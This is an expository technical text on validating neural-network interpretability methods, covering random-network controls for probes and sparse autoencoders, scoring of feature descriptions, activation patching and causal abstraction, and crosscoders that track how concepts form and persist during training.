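In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar check for neural networks, which is to repeat the analysis on B copies of the network with random weights and compute

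p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. For the language model BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. This is probably because a random network still gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with bad reviews. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

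The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is present in the word vectors that enter the network and survives random layers. The same holds for geography. In Pythia-160M, a linear probe on the word vectors for place names explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. By the end of the network, trained layers did significantly better than random ones, so training had added some information, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

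### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors* in 2018, mainly for image classifiers. To find one for stripes, a researcher collects striped pictures and random pictures, fits a linear classifier that separates their activation vectors, and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The researcher then counts the zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction raises the network's score for "zebra". If 90 out of 100 qualify, stripes score 0.9 for zebras. (Unlike a probe's accuracy, this score already says something about how the output responds to the concept.)

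A classifier can also separate one set of random pictures from another, and the resulting direction gets a score too. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many random sets, and also use random pictures in place of the concept. If stripes score about 0.9 every time, the result is unlikely to be chance when the random "concepts" scatter around 0.5, but it means little when they often reach 0.9 as well.

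Comparing the direction with random sets can't correct a poor choice of pictures. If all the striped pictures show animals outdoors, the direction may partly encode *outdoors*, and it would still score higher than the random sets. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites later studies in which such explanations were inconsistent and depended heavily on the pictures used.

### Scoring a written description

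A language model usually writes the descriptions of SAE features. In automatic scoring, a second model predicts from the description alone where the feature fires in other passages. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

In *simulation* scoring, the second model predicts how strongly the feature fires on each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Suppose a feature fires on "boat" and "harbour", and the first model could describe it in two ways.

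| Word | Actual strength | Predicted from "ships and the sea" | Predicted from "vehicles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| boat | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| harbour | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| early | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.93 for "ships and the sea" and 0.29 for "vehicles". Doubling all the predictions would not change either score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

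In two methods that need less compute, the second model answers yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, it predicts whether a passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it classifies whether the marked words in a passage fit the description. A model that accepts 9 of 10 correct cases and rejects 8 of 10 incorrect ones has a balanced accuracy of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

The scores depend heavily on details of the procedure. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the passages drawn from it, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the description. Together these choices changed the scores more than the SAE's design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the choice of passages alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7 per cent. Detection was the most consistent method,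 while fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

A scorer can also get a high fuzzing score without reading the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The software marked an average of 3.6 words in passages where a GPT-2 feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. The rule used information about how many marks the inactive passages carried, but a version without this information still scored higher than the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844.

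This shows that a score of 0.84 on these tests is poor evidence for a description. It does not show that the language models' verdicts were wrong, because Chen found no sign that the models were counting marks. A better check is to swap descriptions between features. On ordinary passages without such cues, one scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual strengths when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. The descriptions were therefore informative, though far from complete.

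A description based on a feature's strongest examples can also fail when the same meaning appears in other words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features of Top-k SAEs on GPT-2 stayed active. When they raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. Some of the features that switched off may have encoded particular wordings, in which case switching off was correct. But a description of their meaning would then be wrong, even if it fitted the strongest examples.

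An average over all features can hide poor descriptions of the ones that matter most, because it gives them no extra weight. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the features that contribute most to the total activation are systematically harder to interpret than the rest.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the random-network check to SAEs. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained Top-k SAEs on several versions of each. One version was the ordinary trained model, and others had random weights throughout or everywhere except in the word vectors. In the negative control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so even repetitions of the same word produced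 unrelated inputs.

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and completed the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was clearer for the smallest models. Fuzzing is unreliable, but detection gave similar results.

This is probably because a random transformer preserves the identity of its input words. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z has few nonzero entries. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse strengths z but new directions WD. An SAE can recover those strengths as easily as before. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear layers may even make the data look sparser, but they did not determine which effect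 matters more in transformers.

Replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* similarly note that SAEs on random networks find many features that fire on a single word, and that these are the easiest to describe and predict. One reply cites a control that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer model with random weights. Its SAE had features for single words such as "nature" and "file", but the researchers could make little sense of the others.

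This reply is a convincing defence of SAEs, but it means accepting the criticism of the scores. "Fires on the word *nature*" is an accurate description of a feature in a random network, so its high score is correct, but the score is not evidence that the network learned the concept.

### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They began with artificial data that had 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Each SAE had the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all common ones.

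The exception was the Top-k SAE, which recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three designs recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The test is harsh in one respect, since 20 active features must share 100 dimensions, whereas 160 shared 2,304 in their experiments on a real model. But it still shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well without recovering the right features.

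Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on a real model, Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. The first kept every feature's direction fixed at a random value. The second let each direction move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at or above 0.8. The third fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each feature fired and the direction it added.

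A restricted SAE reached an explanation score of 0.87, and a full one reached 0.90. The table gives other results for one SAE design. *Sparse probing* tests how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. *Causal editing* copies feature values from, say, Tokyo to Paris and tests whether the model changes the country it names without changing other facts.

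| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, come from different restricted SAEs. No single restricted SAE matched the full SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, full SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, though the differences were often small.

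The SAEs with random directions still had a fully trained encoder, which determines when each feature fires. Explanation scores and sparse probing depend only on when features fire, so SAEs with random encoder weights are a fairer control for these two measures. They did worse. Only about 30 per cent of their features had an explanation score above 0.7, and their probing score kept roughly 60 per cent of the full SAE's advantage over guessing.

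A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, far more than chance would give. This objection has limits, because a stricter version with a cosine of 0.95 to the random start allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a true feature. That version still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs learn "lazily", by making small adjustments to random directions. In one SAE, the explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, when most directions had barely moved, and ended at 0.86. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports mixed evidence from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Features that matched one of the network's neurons ended up almost perpendicular to their starting directions, while the other features had a median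 cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs. Lazy learning may therefore describe only some features well.

### What the random controls prove

Features from a random network cannot be concepts that the network learned, yet they can score about as well as features from a trained one. A high score therefore isn't enough to show that a feature is a learned concept. The frozen SAEs likewise suggest that a high score isn't enough to show that an SAE learned the feature during its own training, but this evidence is weaker because each frozen SAE still learned something.

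Concluding that SAEs learn nothing also requires assuming that these scores would rise noticeably if SAEs did learn something. The controls undermine that assumption because a single-word feature can already get a perfect score, so a more abstract feature can't score higher. Heap and colleagues explicitly say that SAEs may capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs".

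### Measures that separate trained from random

Heap and colleagues found one difference between trained and random models that did not show up in the explanation scores. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. A feature that fires on one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract concepts, while in random models it stayed lower. But the noise control had high entropy throughout, because its features fired on words indiscriminately. High entropy therefore suggests an abstract concept only when the feature also has an accurate description.

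Reproducibility may also distinguish trained networks from random ones. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, the features' stability across seeds mostly disappeared when the network had random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues also report that stable features had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many perfect scores.

Known facts about the data can serve the same purpose. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A chess position has properties that anyone can check and that involve more than the identity of the latest move. Ordinary text rarely comes with known properties to check against.

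*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in the raw dimensions of activation vectors, without using an SAE. It runs the same search on random networks and reports a clear separation between trained and random networks.

| Model | Score with trained weights | Score with random weights | Concepts found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
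| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random scores are still above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between word vectors that survive the random layers. If a trained model scores 0.8, perhaps a third of the gap between that score and chance therefore comes from the input alone. Detecting this requires comparing the model with a random copy of itself.

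## Causal role: whether the network uses the concept

A network may not use a feature even when the feature's description is accurate. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the feature and check whether the output changes as the concept's meaning predicts. For example, if a direction encodes "this text is in French", moving an activation vector along it should turn an English continuation into a French one on the same subject.

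### Removing, adding and copying

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. Researchers set a neuron to zero, or replace its value with its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or its value on another input (resampling). *Steering* moves the activation vector along a concept's direction, as in the French example, by a distance the researcher chooses. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, avoids that choice by copying the value from a run on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as three runs. The researcher runs the network on an ordinary prompt, then on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant information, and then repeats one run with a single component's value copied from the other. Copying the altered value into the ordinary run tests whether the component is necessary,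 and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient.

These methods can give conflicting results for the same neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had the small language model Qwen3-0.6B choose between two answers to questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the twelve neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and varied by only about 0.12 from question to question. The model depended on this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

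A second experiment used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose first step leads to Simba and whose second leads to Scar. Yavuz took the values of twelve neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the film's main character is and copied them into the two-step run, and Qwen3-1.7B then answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across all the two-step questions, three models started their answers with the intermediate name in 26 of 32 cases, and copying random neurons never had this effect. This is better evidence that the neurons carry relevant content, because the new answer matches the copied content. However, copying values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

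Even a specific effect is not conclusive evidence that the network uses the concept. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, SAE features that had stayed close to random directions did as well at causal editing as fully trained ones.

### Causal abstraction and a sum of three numbers

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole hypothesis about how a network computes its answer, whereas a single successful edit tests one concept. The hypothesis is an algorithm with named intermediate variables. An *alignment map* φ re-expresses a layer's activation vector in new coordinates, without losing information, and assigns some of those coordinates to each variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as changing the matching coordinates in the network.

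Suppose the task is to add three numbers, a, b and c. One algorithm computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. A network has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c,

and outputs h₁. On the input (1, 2, 3) its activation vector is (6, 0), and on (4, 5, 1) it is (10, 8). If we run the algorithm on the first input but give S its value from the second, which is 9, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. A matching intervention on the network should also give 12.

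| Copied from the second run | New activation vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| Neuron 2 | (6, 8) | 6 |
| Half the sum of the neurons | (12, 6) | 12 |

Half the sum of the two neurons works as S, although neither neuron does on its own. This requires half their difference, which equals c, to keep its value from the first run. The alignment map here is a change of axes, like the rotation of size and brightness.

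*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests that the network passes:

IIA = (interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (interventions tried).

It is 100 per cent for this map. Distributed alignment search finds maps automatically by adjusting a rotation of the layer until the network's outputs under intervention match the algorithm's as often as possible.

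A rival algorithm, which computes T = b + c and then outputs a + T, can't fit this network under any map. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce the vector (6, 0), so the same intervention always makes the network produce the same output for both. But if T is replaced with its value from (4, 5, 1), which is 6, the rival algorithm outputs 7 for the first input and 8 for the second.

Suppose the network has three hidden neurons that store a, b and c separately, and it outputs their sum. The coordinates (a + b, a − b, c) give the original algorithm an IIA of 100 per cent, and the coordinates (a, b + c, b − c) give its rival the same score. Both maps are linear. But the network adds all three numbers in one step, without computing a + b or b + c separately.

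### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is, using networks so small that the researchers could list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

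They first searched for *circuits*, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that account for the behaviour. They deleted everything outside each candidate and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR perfectly. Eighty-five circuits passed. They then looked for ways to label every neuron in each circuit with a logic gate whose values matched the neuron's activations. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent labellings, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

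They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for groups of neurons that could hold its variables. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each. So the circuit, the interpretation of a given circuit, the algorithm and the algorithm's location in the network were all ambiguous.

XOR may exaggerate the problem because its four distinct inputs leave a great deal undetermined. When the researchers increased the number of logic gates a network learned at once from one to four, the number of explanations fell. But as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to about 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

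A network that tells handwritten zeros from ones gave a similar result. The researchers couldn't enumerate the circuits in its large early layers, but its small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the early layers could continue into each of these.

### Redundant circuits in language models

Whether this matters for language models depends on how the alternatives differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues used an automatic search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence of tokens, then the start of the same sequence again, and must continue it. They varied how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, which suggested specialisation, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections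 shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The search seems to have selected among redundant connections based on small differences in the data.

The researchers also trained small transformers on a task they had designed to need two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the tests were insensitive.

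By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits obtained by varying seven defensible choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable. The two results are compatible, since changing how one measures a circuit may have a larger effect than changing the input words. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components, such as entire layers of neurons, stay consistent across inputs but are largely the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary from input to input.

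Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to make Qwen3-1.7B prefer "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. In most of these cases, the model had only weakly preferred the right answer, so a small contribution from almost any relevant neurons may have been enough.

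### Any algorithm in any network

The maps discussed so far were linear or assigned variables directly to neurons, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any one-to-one map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any such map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions.

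| Condition | Meaning | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number all the possible inputs | True of texts and digital images |
| No lost information | Different inputs give different activation vectors at every layer | Almost certain for transformers with random weights, if numbers have unlimited precision; ReLU layers can violate it |
| Reachable outputs | At every layer, some activation vector makes each possible output the clear winner | Seems to hold for language models in practice, though not guaranteed |
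| Enough room | Every variable can have its own neuron, in the right order, with one to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| Correct answers | The network already solves the task | False of untrained networks |

The two-neuron addition network escapes the theorem because it loses information: it can't distinguish (1, 2, 3) from (2, 1, 3).

The proof constructs the map in two parts. The first part assigns each activation vector that occurs in ordinary runs a code in which every coordinate alone identifies the whole vector. Such codes exist because there are only countably many of these vectors but uncountably many real numbers. The second part handles the hybrid codes that interchange interventions create by combining coordinates from different runs. If no ordinary run produces a given hybrid, the map can translate it back into any unused activation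 vector. The hybrid determines what the algorithm would output, so the map translates it into a vector from which the remaining layers produce that output.

In the addition task, if the algorithm being tested computes a + b first, this map would send the hybrid of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 1) to a vector that yields 12. For the rival algorithm, it would send the same hybrid to a vector that yields 7. Because the map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, a perfect IIA is no evidence of how the network computes.

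The theorem guarantees that such a map exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, made of invertible neural networks, on a simple language task. The model reads that one of two people gave something away and must name the other. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned. Only the two largest of the four Pythia sizes tested learn this task, yet the maps reached 100 per cent IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes.

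The theorem doesn't explain this result, since random models fail its last condition. The experiment is in one respect more damaging than the theorem, because a map fitted to a network that can't do the task must supply much of the solution. But in a smaller experiment on judging whether two pairs of objects match, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible maps were not powerful enough.

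If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss concepts that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow every map, they can confirm any hypothesis. This is the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit between the two extremes. Powerful probes raise the same difficulty.

### Illusory subspaces

A linear map can also mislead. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that editing a subspace may change the output by activating a normally dormant parallel pathway. Suppose one neuron is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. A second neuron affects the output but is 0 on every ordinary input. Copying either neuron's value from a run with the concept into a run without it does not change the output.

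Copying only the component along the diagonal between the two neurons changes the activation vector from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because the second neuron is now active. The diagonal correlates with the concept and controls the output, so it looks like the concept's direction, although the network never uses the concept here. Copying both neurons in full produces (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the illusion.

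Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such illusions may be artefacts of how one evaluates the edit, that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causation, and that the edit still predicts and controls the output. That defence is reasonable for someone who only wants control, but it doesn't support the claim that the network uses the concept in its ordinary operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This is misleading if it activates hidden pathways, though it is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. They propose a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, which reduces the risk without removing it.

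### Accepting several explanations

One response to the ambiguity is to accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. If two accounts of a network both let people predict and control it, the choice between them may not matter much.

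The pragmatic view works well when the alternatives agree on everything anyone might want to predict, as the redundant copying circuits seem to, but poorly when they agree only on the tests researchers happened to run. The two algorithms for adding three numbers make the same predictions on every ordinary input, but correcting an error in one step of the calculation would require a different edit under each. The pragmatic view also does not rule out a lookup table, which predicts perfectly on the cases it contains.

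Some explanations may be the same explanation in different coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which changes of coordinates are harmless when each concept occupies a block of several numbers. Any invertible change within a block preserves the causal meaning of every concept built on the blocks. Moving the numbers to new positions also preserves it, if the record of which numbers belong to which concept is updated to match. Any other change breaks at least one possible abstraction.

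When two yes-or-no concepts each have their own coordinate, the first coordinate can be replaced with one that records whether the two concepts differ. Setting the first concept to "no" then requires copying the second coordinate into the first, so fixing one coordinate at a constant value can't set that concept.

Zaghw and colleagues also transferred edits between separately trained networks on artificial data. They excluded six of the ten receiving networks for poor reconstruction. In the other four, the error was at most 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.007 in the network they had designed the edits for.

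The theorem removes some apparent disagreements between explanations and gives a sound reason to edit whole blocks instead of single coordinates. It does not answer Sutter and colleagues, because it assumes that the blocks and a correct abstraction are already known, and the dispute is over how anyone could identify them.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an explanation without choosing one. They make variants of each network that should work in the same way, then compare the variants' activation vectors. They tested networks implementing six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The four algorithms based on sorting had an average similarity score of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the two based on counting. The method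 may save work, since an explanation of a small model could also apply to a large one. But both of the earlier problems remain, because making variants of a language model requires a circuit that someone has already found, and the comparison measures only linear similarity.

### Restricting the maps

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this dilemma, arguing that if any map between physical states and program states counts as implementation, ordinary objects implement almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the result of Sutter and colleagues as a stronger argument of the same kind. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, because the map does allow control. They would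 restrict the maps only when the algorithm is supposed to explain what the network does.

Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures match. The pairs match if the pictures are the same within both pairs or different within both. If the child does this by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the results, we would expect a child who learned with shapes and faces to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong, however well it fitted the original pictures. A map that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect success on new cases.

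On this view the theorem still holds, but researchers have to show something different, and the restriction to linear maps becomes a hypothesis about networks instead of part of the definition. Some evidence supports that hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the largest Pythia model's progress on the naming task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while flexible maps were nearly perfect from the start.

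Still, linearity alone doesn't make an explanation correct, as the three-neuron addition network and the illusory diagonal show. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further safeguards: assigning separate parts of the network to separate variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. According to the paper, contrived maps can still pass.

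### Testing the map on new inputs

Requiring a map to generalise is the best answer to Sutter and colleagues, because a lookup table can't handle cases it doesn't contain. Their own experiment supports this requirement. The maps passed a test on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the names had not appeared in training. The test therefore has to change something irrelevant to the concept's meaning, such as who the two people are, rather than only use new examples of the same kind.

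The test is informative only if maps fitted to networks that do use the concept also pass it. Geiger and colleagues cite an encouraging study in which Jing Huang and others, using only linear maps, found that locating the causal variables for a task helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of it. One such version changed the currency in a question about whether a price lies between two numbers.

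Testing generalisation does much less to resolve the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found. Both alignments of the three-neuron addition network hold for all numbers, so no new input can distinguish them. Goodman's problem also remains. The random-network check described earlier can still help if it uses the same class of maps and the same unfamiliar inputs. If the map succeeds on the trained network but not on random ones, that is reasonable evidence that training produced something that works like the concept, even though several algorithms may describe it equally well.

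## Persistence: what further training does to a concept

A concept that a network demonstrably uses may still be lost in further training. Developers turn one base model, which has learned only to predict text, into a series of chat and reasoning models, and companies then adapt those to their own documents. A concept *persists* through such training if it is the same in earlier and later states of the same network. Researchers can compare directions between these states without first matching features, because the axes of activation space carry over.

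Further training can preserve any one of a concept's information, direction and effect on behaviour without the other two. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) draws roughly this distinction. The *information* persists if a new probe, fitted to the later activations, can still separate the classes. The *direction* persists if the vector that separated the classes before further training still points the same way. The *effect on behaviour* persists if changing the concept still changes the output as it did before.

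*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives a formula that shows how a model can keep the information after the direction changes. Suppose a probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves whose centres are d standard deviations apart. The chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, a measure called AUC, is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If training rotates the separating direction by an angle θ, and the two classes form equal round clouds, the old probe's separation falls from d to d·cos θ.

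| Rotation | Cosine | AUC of old probe, d = 2 | AUC of old probe, d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 63° | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A refitted probe would score 0.92 or 1.00 in every row. How much the old probe's score drops depends on the angle and on how far apart the classes originally were, so the cosine alone is weak evidence of whether a probe has failed.

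### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved during training. Training a separate SAE on each one would mix changes in the network with differences between the SAEs. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns a single dictionary for all of them. It takes in the activation vectors h₁, h₂, … that the checkpoints compute for the same input, and produces one list of strengths:

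z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b).

Each checkpoint c has its own decoder D_c, which rebuilds that checkpoint's vector as ĥ_c = D_c z + b_c. Training lowers

L = Σ_c ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i zᵢ‖D_c,i‖,

where D_c,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. A feature thus has one strength per input but a different direction at each checkpoint. If it is no help in rebuilding some checkpoint's vectors, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards length zero. The lengths therefore show when a feature exists, and the angles show how it rotates.

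This design counts a feature as the same if it fires on the same inputs. That is reasonable, but it means a crosscoder can't represent a concept whose coverage slowly widens, say from *dog* to *pet*, as one changing feature. It has to blend the two concepts into one fixed feature or split them into separate ones. A second weakness especially affects claims about new concepts. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to fire often and on unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

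### How concepts form in pretraining

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to follow how language models learn that a verb must agree with its subject. They studied three models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B, and chose checkpoints at which accuracy or the activations changed sharply. The Pythia checkpoints were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and compared two or three checkpoints at a middle layer.

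For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct word. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over the three checkpoints compared. The table gives these shares for some of Pythia's features.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
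| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early on, the model relied on detectors for single tokens and irregular forms. Later it relied more on detectors for grammatical categories, and new ones kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had levelled off. Constant behaviour therefore does not prove that the concepts behind it stayed the same. A crosscoder feature has one firing pattern by construction, so these numbers track the model coming to depend on different features, rather than the detector for "ans" growing into a detector for plurals.

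BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, showed a similar change. After 6 billion tokens, it had a feature that detected main verbs only in English. A feature for relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish was important at all three later checkpoints. By 341 billion tokens, languages in the Latin script shared more of their most important features, but most of the features Hindi shared with the others were for punctuation.

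The labels in this study are somewhat subjective, since people wrote them after reading the texts on which each feature fired most strongly. The effects were also estimated from gradients rather than measured by removing each feature. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) does support the general picture. The researchers trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed at around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features for continuing a repeated sequence mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features, and the more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was only 0.31.

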